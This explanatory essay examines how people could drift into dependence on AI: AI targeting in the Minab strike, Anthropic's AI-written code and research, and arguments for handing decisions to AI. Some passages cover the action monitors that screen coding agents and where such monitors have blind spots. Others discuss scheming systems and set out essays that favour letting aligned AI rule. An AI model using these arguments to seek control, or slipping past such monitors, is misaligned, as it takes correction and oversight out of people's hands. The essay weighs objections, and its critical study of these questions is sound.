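Drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens won political rights partly because states needed them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. *The Intelligence Curse* describes this need as a source of bargaining power, which citizens can use to remove leaders who neglect them.

Police officers and soldiers have influence over a government because they can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. Even a totalitarian ruler has to keep the guards content. A government with automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would need far fewer guards. Engineers could design the machines to refuse unlawful orders, which might work well, but the power to refuse would then belong to the designers instead of thousands of people who have relatives among the people they are told to suppress.

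Governments will have good reasons to automate as well as bad ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI administration to bring benefits, including less petty corruption, lower crime and more efficient services. They also expect rivalry between states to encourage automation, because a country that relied on slower human officials and soldiers could fall behind. In their milder scenario, citizens live under a government that works better than today's but needs them less. In the extreme one, AI systems write and interpret laws so complicated that nobody can deal with them without an AI's help, and the state comes to treat human participation as a source of error.

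### How formal authority outlasts real choice

A government can lose much of its ability to choose without any change to its constitution. Imagine a finance minister who receives a budget of 40,000 items from an AI system. She can legally reject it, but the few analysts left in her ministry would use the same system to draft an alternative, and parliament would use it to check that alternative. The system would also forecast the effects of rejecting the original budget. If the forecast were alarming and she had only a week to decide, she would probably sign. Voters could replace her, but her successor would depend on the same system.

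Kulveit and colleagues describe the same arrangement across a whole legislature. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the existing law is. Kokotajlo's comparison with a child king and his vizier fits well, except that no single AI system would need to be scheming.

The minister might still have real control over broad aims. She could tell the system to cut military spending by a tenth and spend the money on housing, then check the accounts to see whether it had. This control could last a long time, and most ministers already work roughly this way with their civil servants. It works less well for aims that are hard to state or measure, which are often moral ones, such as treating claimants with respect.

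### Maven and the strike on Minab

The best-documented recent example of machine-assisted government decisions is the US military's use of the Maven Smart System in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a platform built on software from Palantir, combines intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that forces using Maven struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

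A day has 86,400 seconds, so the average on the first day was

86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000 targets = 86.4 seconds per target.

Over a 30-day month, the same sum gives about 200 seconds per target.

These averages measure the interval between strikes, not the time a person spent on each one, because people can review targets in parallel. Ten teams working round the clock would have had 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, and fifty teams would have had 72 minutes. Planners could also have approved many of the opening targets long before the war. The 86-second average isn't enough to judge whether the review was careless without the number of reviewers and the dates of their approvals.

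Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, which makes meaningful human control harder. He added that a single design flaw can cause outsized harm when machines do so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), which takes the figure of 1,000 targets from the Washington Post, argues that the technology doesn't lessen the need for human judgement.

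On the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the basic error was that the military hadn't updated its intelligence record after the site changed.

Responsibility for the strike is disputed, and the Pentagon hadn't released the findings of its inquiry by late November 2026. O'Connor writes that press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a partisan newsletter's account of a Bloomberg investigation, adds staffing cuts to the list. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)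 reports that the retired general David Petraeus thinks a person made the final decision. It also relays Bloomberg's report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, and a UN mission's finding that there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

The companies involved don't accept blame. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

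Several of these accounts could be true at once. A person may have approved a recommendation that the software had correctly derived from an outdated record. If Petraeus is right, a person had the formal authority, but they may not have had the time and information to decide otherwise. People also make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that copies current military tasks can speed up such errors, and that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

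In response to Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Using more AI may well be sensible, since software can compare thousands of old records with new satellite images faster than analysts can. But a failure in one system became a reason to add another, and human analysts get less practice as software does more of the checking.

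A military that went back to human targeting would prepare targets much more slowly. Suppose an analyst needs four hours to prepare a target properly. Preparing a thousand targets a day would then take 500 analysts working eight-hour shifts. A command that had kept only 50 analysts could prepare 100 targets a day. Going back would become hard once commanders had planned their wars around a thousand.

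Giving up that speed might hurt the military's chances of winning less than that, though. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. According to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, the head of Central Command had told the White House by July that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November. If the extra strikes achieved little, the military could lose less by slowing down than it would expect from its own statistics, and relying on those statistics would lead it to overestimate its dependence.

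### AI that writes software and does AI research

Dependence has probably gone furthest inside the companies that build AI. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that as of May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Fortune (2026) adds that Anthropic's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025. The use of coding agents is spreading outside the labs too. Anthropic found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

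At that rate, within a year most of a company's software could be code that none of its staff wrote. Suppose a company's engineers wrote one unit of code per quarter for four years, 16 units in all. The company then starts adding eight units a quarter, of which an AI system writes 6.4 (80%) and people write 1.6. AI-written code will overtake human-written code in the fourth quarter at the new rate. Real companies will differ, because lines of code are a poor measure of value and new code often replaces old.

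AI's share of research is harder to measure than its share of code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking, among other things, the share of AI research that AI performs. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, reports that by this measure Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from 1% in March. Claude collaborates with people on more than 90% of the work and does none of it fully autonomously.

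The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then rated how automated it was on a scale devised by the nonprofit Epoch AI. Claude "leads" a task, roughly, when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise. An obvious weakness is that Claude models assessed Claude's own contribution. The share of tasks also may not reflect their importance, since choosing which experiment to run may matter more than running ten of them.

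A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

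Those two figures allow a rough estimate of dependence. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, and the effects simply add up, the pace without AI would be

2 − 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.2.

Anthropic would lose 0.8 of its current pace of 2, or 40%, and still be a little faster than it used to be. But METR's estimates of the current pace range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. Assuming the same 80%, the company would lose little of its pace at the bottom of that range and about half at the top. Lorica also notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast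 automated AI research.

On the central estimate, a lab could still manage without using AI for research, but its competitors would pull ahead, and being a year behind can leave a lab with nothing to sell. The bigger worry is that if AI does most of the work of designing its successors, people might be unable to build or repair the newest systems themselves. Anyone who depended on those systems for other purposes would then also depend on AI to build and repair them.

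### Why it is hard to remove one system alone

AI systems also depend on one another. According to KSL, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. That month it screened more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor reviews actions afterward. IT之家 reports that it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and that about 50 of the highest priority go to people.

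People couldn't take over the first monitor's job. Someone who checked a decision every ten seconds for eight hours would get through 2,880 a day, or about 60,000 in a month of 21 working days. Checking a billion decisions in a month would take more than 16,000 such people. So Anthropic can't safely keep the agents without the monitor, and if it removed both, it would also lose the agents' research.

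The monitor also influences what people see. Human reviewers receive the 50 transcripts it ranks highest, so if its criteria for a serious problem were slightly wrong, they might never see the cases that would reveal the error.

A system becomes harder to remove as more systems connect to it, even if the system itself doesn't change. Removing one of two systems that exchange data breaks one connection, while removing one of ten that all exchange data with each other breaks nine. A hospital could install a scheduling system that is easy to remove at first. Five years later, the pharmacy, the laboratory and the ambulance service might all have built their own systems around it, and the hospital would depend on it more without anyone there having decided to.

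Dependence is harder to escape when several systems come from the same AI model. Suppose a bank used one model to create its payment software, the tests for that software and the monitor that looks for fraud, then discovered that the model leaves subtle security holes. The bank would have reason to distrust all three and would have to replace them together, without being able to rely on any of them to check the work.

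The bank would probably turn to another AI company, and the switch might go quite well. Many AI systems can read the languages its software is written in, and a good model from a competitor might find the flaws faster than the bank's remaining engineers. The difficulty of removing a particular system also depends partly on how the software is designed, because clear boundaries between components make it easier to replace them one at a time. But the bank would still depend on AI, and returning the work to people would require engineers who still understood the code.

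### How the domains feed one another

Legislatures do restrain companies, but they could find it harder to restrain AI firms if the government came to need those firms' money. Suppose a law requiring human review cut the firms' profits, and the taxes they paid, by a tenth. If the firms supplied 11.5% of state revenue, which is what all corporate taxes supply in the average OECD country, the government would lose 1.15% of its income. If they supplied 75%, as oil does in Saudi Arabia, it would lose 7.5% and have to make up the difference by taxing citizens who no longer earned much. Even legislators who wanted the review would then have to justify the budget crisis it caused.

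Attempts to fix one domain can weaken another. If AI took people's jobs, the state could tax AI firms and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues support redistribution through taxes, but they warn that this would shift the burden onto the state. Citizens who used to fund the government would live on its payments, which would shift leverage from them to the government. Even if the payments were generous for decades, they would depend on the goodwill of a government that no longer needed much from the recipients except their votes.

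A ministry that runs on a few companies' models has a reason to keep those companies in business, and an army that plans its strikes with them has a stronger one. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) lists importance to national security among the features that distinguish AI from earlier automation. He explores what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. Systems that depend on each other could also fail together, and *Why do we need social singularity?* describes a scenario in which AI erodes economic and political systems, making them more likely to collapse.

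These links don't have to favour AI firms. Kulveit and colleagues call the influence of one domain on another "agnostic to human values", and give the tobacco industry's long campaign to shape law and opinion as an example of the harm it can do. Voters can also use the same links to tax tobacco. A democracy that works well when the money from AI arrives could use its laws to spread the wealth and preserve human jobs where they matter most, and each success would make the next law easier to pass.

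Governments can therefore set terms for AI more easily before they depend on it. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil, and it could set its terms while the oil companies still needed its permission. Governments are in a similar position with AI today because they get most of their money from other sources and workers can still strike. To pass a law that shares out AI profits or protects human oversight, they would have to confront a young industry now, but in twenty years that industry might be their main source of income.

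## The view that dependence will be slow and limited

Some researchers think AI will spread slowly enough to give governments time to pass laws. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) compared AI's scale to that of the industrial revolution, but he expects the changes to take decades.

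Narayanan describes four stages of AI adoption: researchers improve a model's capabilities, companies turn it into products, early users experiment, and organisations rebuild their work around it. He thinks the last stage has hardly begun, even in software engineering. He compares this to the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one engine that drove its machines through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, owners tried simply replacing the engine, which didn't work. They took 40 years to learn to send power wherever a machine needed it and to arrange the building as an assembly line, with new training, hiring practices and labour laws to match.

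Speeding up one part of a job also does less than people expect. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, the rest being deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI cut that third to nothing and left the rest alone, engineers would work

1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times as fast.

Anthropic's experience partly fits this, since its output of code has risen far more than METR's estimate of how fast it improves its models.

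Unreliable systems slow dependence further. An agent that scores 70% on a test might get the same 70% of tasks right every time, in which case a firm can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail at random on three attempts in ten, and then somebody has to check everything it does. Both agents would get the same score on the benchmarks Narayanan's team examined. The team measured reliability separately in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. If people decide what to delegate based on results, erratic results should make them delegate less.

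### Capability and power

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish a system's intelligence from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They argue that many limits on a system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. An AI system might design a cancer drug in an afternoon, but testing the drug could still require thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

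Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals, the smartest people alive would be presidents. This is a good reason not to assume that a very intelligent system will be powerful. But presidents get much of their power from their offices, and an AI system could get power the same way. If a minister signs whatever budget the system writes, it gains her authority over the budget without having to outwit anyone.

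The sceptics also expect dependence to stay limited because they think people's performance depends mostly on knowledge and tools, not biology, so better AI makes people better too. They predict, for instance, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams with simple software at forecasting elections, because those teams already get nearly everything they can from the data. If they're right, a government would lose little by going back to its human forecasters. In many other fields, though, the best human teams would be using advanced AI. The argument is therefore a reason to expect limited dependence on systems that act alone, but people could still depend on AI as a tool.

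In July 2026, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, with a few possible exceptions in narrow domains. This supporting claim looks weaker since Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis four months later. But he also said that AI does best where people can check the answer, and few kinds of work are easier to check than a formal proof.

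Narayanan expects knowledge workers to become something like crane operators, who let the machine do the lifting but stay in control. The comparison allows for heavy dependence, since builders can't put up a skyscraper without a crane. But a crane doesn't choose where to put the load, so the comparison doesn't fit a system with discretion, such as one that decides who gets a kidney.

### Doctors, engineers and central banks

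People already depend on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Few patients could check a diagnosis, and few drivers could check the design of a bridge. It would still be odd to say that doctors and engineers rule over everyone else. A patient can sue a surgeon or find another one, and a city owns its bridges and can hire different engineers.

Central banks are a closer parallel, because they make decisions for a whole country. Britain's government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, and the Bank chooses interest rates to meet it. When inflation passed 11% in October 2022, people who had never heard of the Bank's models could tell from their shopping bills that the Bank had missed its 2% target. Parliament could also have changed the Bank's mandate without understanding the models.

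Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar institutions to restrain the use of AI. They note that most American doctors report using AI, but this includes transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They credit malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation with keeping doctors from handing their decisions to AI.

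Liability may not always limit dependence on these systems. Courts often judge a doctor by what competent colleagues would have done. Once most of those colleagues consult a system that is right more often than they are, a doctor takes a legal risk by overruling it.

The comparison applies to superintelligence only if someone can judge the system's work. A patient in a malpractice case doesn't need to understand surgery, because another surgeon can testify. Anyone judging a superintelligence would have to be nearly as capable as the system without sharing its faults, and the only candidates might be other AI systems.

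Penalties would also have to work. A surgeon who loses her licence loses her livelihood, but a fine for an AI system's mistake falls on the company that runs it. The fine helps only if the company can still correct the system. Customers would also need to be able to switch providers, and Narayanan and Kapur (2026) worry in *Up the Stack* that AI companies' move into products will lock customers in.

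People would also have to notice when the system failed them. Central banking suits delegation because statisticians publish the inflation rate. There is no comparable published measure of unfairness, so a system that made slightly worse moral choices every year could go unchallenged for a long time. The pace of decisions matters too. The Bank's rate-setters meet eight times a year, so people have plenty of time to argue about each decision before the next.

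Much of the necessary law doesn't exist yet. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, say that standards, enforcement and liability protect the public in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, but call comparable mechanisms for AI "nascent or absent". Legislators could probably build them in a decade or two, so much depends on how fast AI is spreading.

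### How far AI has spread

Surveys from 2026 suggest that many people use AI but most don't use it much. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau survey figures showing that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reported that in the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

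None of these figures measures how much work AI does. A share of businesses counts small and large businesses equally. Gallup's 53% includes people who open a chatbot once every few months, and McKinsey's 37% includes companies where the effect on profit was tiny. Narayanan's 2025 slides on *AI as Normal Technology* give a more useful measure. About 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week.

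However, use can jump when a supplier changes a default. Narayanan and Kapoor report that nearly a year after OpenAI released its slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. They cite this as evidence of slow adoption. But they also say that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began picking the model automatically, which didn't require users to learn or decide anything.

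The job market looks fairly normal too. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed in 2026 that US unemployment was below 5% and that employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Narayanan adds that there are more radiologists than a decade ago, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that the profession would nearly vanish. This is good evidence against imminent mass unemployment, but jobs are a poor measure of dependence. A hospital could employ more radiologists than ever and still be unable to manage without AI if each of them read twice as many scans with its help.

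### Why the length of tasks tells a different story

AI's abilities are growing much faster than its use. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, tracks what METR calls a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. METR puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so in a year the horizon would grow by a factor of

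2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10.

If the share of US businesses using AI doubled that fast, it would go from a quarter to all of them in just over seven months.

The two trends can differ this much because they measure different things. METR mostly gives models software tasks with clear goals and checkable answers. A company has to find a use for the model, connect it to old records, satisfy its lawyers and retrain its staff. It also needs the model to succeed far more than half the time, unless it can check the work cheaply. In the abstract for a 2026 talk, *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work*, Narayanan complains that the available evidence over-emphasises capabilities when the real bottlenecks come later.

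METR's trend roughly indicates what work organisations might soon be able to hand over to AI, and the surveys roughly indicate how many have started. Neither measures dependence, because that would require knowing how much worse people would do without AI. The trend doesn't refute the sceptics, since Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

### How experts rated the loss of human agency

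Saeri and colleagues asked 272 specialists in AI risk, from 37 countries, to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which included people delegating key decisions to AI and becoming disempowered or mentally enfeebled. Experts rated the severity only of risks in which they claimed expertise, and 127 claimed expertise in this one.

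Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic precautions, the experts' average probability of catastrophe from loss of agency was between 5% and 10%. Without new precautions, loss of agency was not among the five most severe risks, which all scored at least 3.44 out of 5.

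The experts worried more about who would control AI. They estimated an 18% chance that the centralisation of power would cause a catastrophe without new precautions, and an 11% chance with them. They ranked "overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional and material dependence on AI, only 20th of the 24 risks for severity. But when all the experts picked the three risks that most concerned them, overreliance and unsafe use came eighth.

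These ratings give the sceptics some support, at least for the next few years. But five years is a short time for the worst effects of dependence to appear, and the severity scale had no category for the loss of skills or practical control. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find security disasters easier to picture than gradual social change. They also warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best general forecasters do. So the 5% to 10% forecast of catastrophe may well be too high, but the severity rankings could understate how dependent people will become.

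### Whether slow adoption only delays dependence

Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, and afterwards they couldn't do without it. So the slowest stage in Narayanan's own account is the one that would make AI hard to give up. If an organisation handed AI another 3% of its decisions each year, it would have handed over 60% after 20 years, possibly without ever making a choice that looked important. Competition could push it to hand over more each year. A slow change might be harder to reverse than a fast one, because the people who remembered the old methods would have retired.

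Several critics make versions of this reply. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* suggests that chief executives may defer to AI on most big decisions even if AI spreads as slowly as the sceptics expect. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly at all.

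Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably answer that a slow process gives people many chances to intervene. They call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. Narayanan thinks a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian even if the systems were aligned, and he wants policy to prevent it. He also describes a "dependence spiral" in his own work, in which using AI for tasks he hasn't mastered erodes what little skill he had, so he tries to learn them first. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks, since both sides think people could drift into dependence, but the sceptics are more confident that people would notice and stop.

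That confidence rests on the history of ordinary technologies, which superintelligence might not resemble. Narayanan says his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if that happens, though they think outside bottlenecks would still apply. They doubt such a discontinuity is close. An August 2026 essay in their index, *At a glance*, reports early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Anthropic found that Claude leads some of its research but does none of it fully autonomously, which is consistent with either view.

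The next few years should provide better evidence. The sceptics' view would be stronger if the time horizon kept growing tenfold a year while AI's share of work hours barely moved, or if human reviewers kept overruling AI systems often and with good results. It would be weaker if firms stopped training junior staff, or if courts began to treat a decision made without AI as negligent.

Outages would be especially informative because they show what people lose when a system is gone. If a hospital's radiologists missed many more tumours in one outage than in a similar one five years earlier, the hospital would have become more dependent on AI, even if surveys counted it as an AI user both times.

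## The case for handing decisions to a system willingly

People who notice they are becoming dependent on AI might decide to carry on anyway. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this would be the right choice if the system were good enough, and a few would deliberately hand it most of society's important decisions.

### Authority as a service

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate, and people ought to obey it, when they would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. He called this influential account the "service conception" because it holds that an authority exists to serve the people under it.

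One of his examples is two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. She should decide on the merits of the case, which are the reasons that already applied to them. Once she has ruled, they should act on the ruling instead of reopening the argument, because otherwise there was no point in going to her.

On this account, people could reasonably defer to a superintelligence whose ethical reasoning they couldn't understand. Disputants who insist on checking every step of the arbitrator's reasoning aren't treating her as an authority. But disputants do need grounds for thinking that she judges such cases better than they would. In the kidney example, the doctors already want to save lives and treat patients fairly. If they would do both better by following the system's choices, the system passes Raz's test, even if nobody can explain how it weighs young patients against old ones.

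Under Raz's test, authority has to be justified separately for each person and each subject. A government may have authority over most people on drug safety, but not over a pharmacologist who knows better. An AI system might have authority over drug doses but none over whom people marry. Raz also made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, and several objections to AI rule start from that exception.

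In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom extended deference from what people should do to what they should value. Anyone who builds a superintelligence has to give it some goal, and he thought they would probably choose badly, because philosophers still disagree about the basics of ethics and earlier generations were confident in moral views that now look terrible. A superintelligence's beliefs would be more likely than ours to be true on most subjects, so Bostrom argued that people should leave as much of that choice to it as they can. Under this approach, which he called "indirect normativity", the designers would give it a method for finding out what to value instead of a list of values.

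One such method, proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is for the system to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. Another is to tell the system to do whatever is morally right. Bostrom pointed out that if the right thing to do were to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, the system might use the atoms in our bodies to do it. He suggested a compromise in which the system could use nearly all of the universe, but not the Milky Way.

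Yudkowsky's method fits Raz's account fairly well because it starts from what people already care about. An instruction to do what is right fits Raz's account only if moral truths give everyone reasons to act, including people who would be horrified by those truths. Philosophers disagree about whether they do, and much of the argument for handing over moral decisions depends on the answer.

### Alexander's five arrangements

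The blogger Scott Alexander defended a handover in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). As Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, Alexander separates two views that critics tend to conflate. Successionists think AI should replace humans as the rulers of Earth, even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety rejects this. Handoverists think people should keep putting their own interests first, but might serve those interests best by putting aligned AI systems in control. Alexander finds this second view plausible. It treats government as a service, much as Raz did, to be judged by how well people fare under it.

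Alexander describes five arrangements, ranging from limited to total AI control, which he calls Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. "Kemalist" alludes to Turkey, where the army long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic, and more than once overthrew an elected government and later returned power to civilians. In political philosophy, a "night-watchman state" does little more than protect people from violence and theft.

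LessWrong's *Handoff* (2026), a reference page on an online forum, lists scope (which decisions the AI systems make) separately from reversibility (how easily people could undo the arrangement), because a ruler with few duties could still be impossible to remove. It also lists how much harm the systems could do, how closely people scrutinise their decisions, how many people or institutions have handed off, how capable the systems are, and who knows about the arrangement. An AI system that ran all of a country's hospitals under a five-year contract would have more scope than one that controlled only its nuclear weapons, but people might find the second much harder to remove.

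Alexander's fifth arrangement has attracted the most criticism. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes him as saying that if people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Alexander suggests the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo, who opposes handover, takes this to be the arrangement Alexander favours, and doubts that anyone could ever establish that an AI was that benevolent.

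The argument depends mostly on the condition that the system is fully aligned with people and much wiser than they are. If it were, people who overruled it would be choosing worse results by their own standards, unless they valued making the decision themselves. A fully aligned system would know if they valued that, and might arrange the world so that people made most of the decisions. The fifth arrangement could then look quite limited in practice, but people would be keeping those decisions only because the system let them.

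### Handing off to systems that reflect on ethics

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further than Alexander in wanting AI systems to work out for themselves what is morally best, even if the answer differs greatly from what people now believe. The essay is a personal guest post written during a visit to the research group Forethought, so the group hasn't taken this position.

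Bentham's Bulldog expects AI systems to make better decisions than people because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster. Evolution favored kindness and honesty in humans only as far as they helped people reproduce, while designers can aim for those qualities directly. A superintelligent world would also pose very hard problems, such as how to share out the resources of space without wasting them on competition, and some might need answers within hours. Bentham's Bulldog says that Claude isn't coherent enough to be president, but that if it were, its decisions would probably be better than those of most presidents.

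That judgement relies largely on how sensibly AI models answer questions about high-stakes decisions. Their answers are reasonable evidence that they could be good advisers, but weaker evidence of how they would behave if they held power, since many people who give excellent advice about power don't follow it once they have power themselves.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that these advantages justify giving AI systems control, not just asking them for advice, because people wouldn't take the advice. People tend to ignore expert opinion on moral questions, and often keep doing things they believe are wrong. But control would make the biggest difference when people would reject the systems' conclusions, so they would have to give up power before they learned what the systems would do with it.

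The essay's case for *reflective* systems depends on how much is at stake in getting ethics right. For example, totalism values a population by the total welfare of everyone in it, while critical-level theories count an extra happy life as an improvement only if it is happy enough. A totalist might want an immense number of barely happy lives, which a critical-level theorist could regard as worse than no lives at all. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that a future built on the wrong theory could miss nearly all the value available.

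The essay compares three futures. In the optimal world, somebody organises everything around the correct moral values. In the compromise world, they organise it around a fair compromise between reasonable moral theories. In the unguided world, nobody organises it around any moral aim, much as today. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise world has less than 10% of the optimal world's value, and that the unguided world has less than 10% of the compromise world's. So if the optimal world is worth 100, the unguided world is worth less than

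100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

These numbers make extremely risky plans look attractive. A plan with a 5% chance of the optimal world and a 95% chance of a worthless one would have an expected value of 5, at least five times that of a guaranteed unguided future. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't propose such a gamble. Most people would think that a world like today's, made much richer and safer, is worth far more than a hundredth of the best possible one, and anyone who agrees has much less reason to hand decisions to a system.

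The essay also doesn't assume that moral truths exist. If they don't, Bentham's Bulldog would have the systems work out which theories people would hold after ideal reflection and give each theory seats in a kind of moral parliament in proportion to its support. If half of humanity would become totalists, the totalists would get half the seats. People could also keep the resources near Earth and let AI systems pursue the greatest possible value in distant parts of space, which resembles Bostrom's compromise over the Milky Way.

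Before people hand over most critical decisions, Bentham's Bulldog would want the systems to meet six conditions:

- **Alignment:** there is strong evidence that they have no hidden motives, either from consistently good behaviour when they could have misbehaved or from research that reads their motives directly.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** they care about finding moral truths, and perhaps professional philosophers judge them better than the best humans at the subject.
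- **No lock-in:** they remain willing to change their values in response to new arguments.
- **Coherence:** their preferences stay stable unless they have a good reason to change them.
- **Intelligence:** they are clever enough for the decisions in question, and immensely cleverer than people before they take over most of them.
- **Testing:** they have already done well with lower stakes, for example by running a company.

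Present systems don't meet these conditions. For example, METR found that public models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There is also some tension between testing a system and wanting it to keep revising its values, because a test shows how the system behaves with its current values. If ten years of reflection led it to new values, people would have to trust a process that nobody could have tested for that long.

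### An earlier and narrower handoff

Bentham's Bulldog asks what the best future would be like, while *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny (Redwood Research, February 2026), is about what to do in an emergency. They define deference as letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions. They think deferring in a rush would be very risky, and would much prefer to have more time. But they expect competition to put anyone who avoids deferring at a growing disadvantage, and think people will eventually be unable to control very capable systems anyway.

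Greenblatt and Stastny set demanding conditions for handing over decisions. The systems must not secretly work against the people who rely on them (scheming), a problem the two mostly leave to other research. The systems must also pursue people's interests faithfully on huge, vague tasks where nobody can check the result. And they need wisdom, meaning good judgement where feedback is poor or absent.

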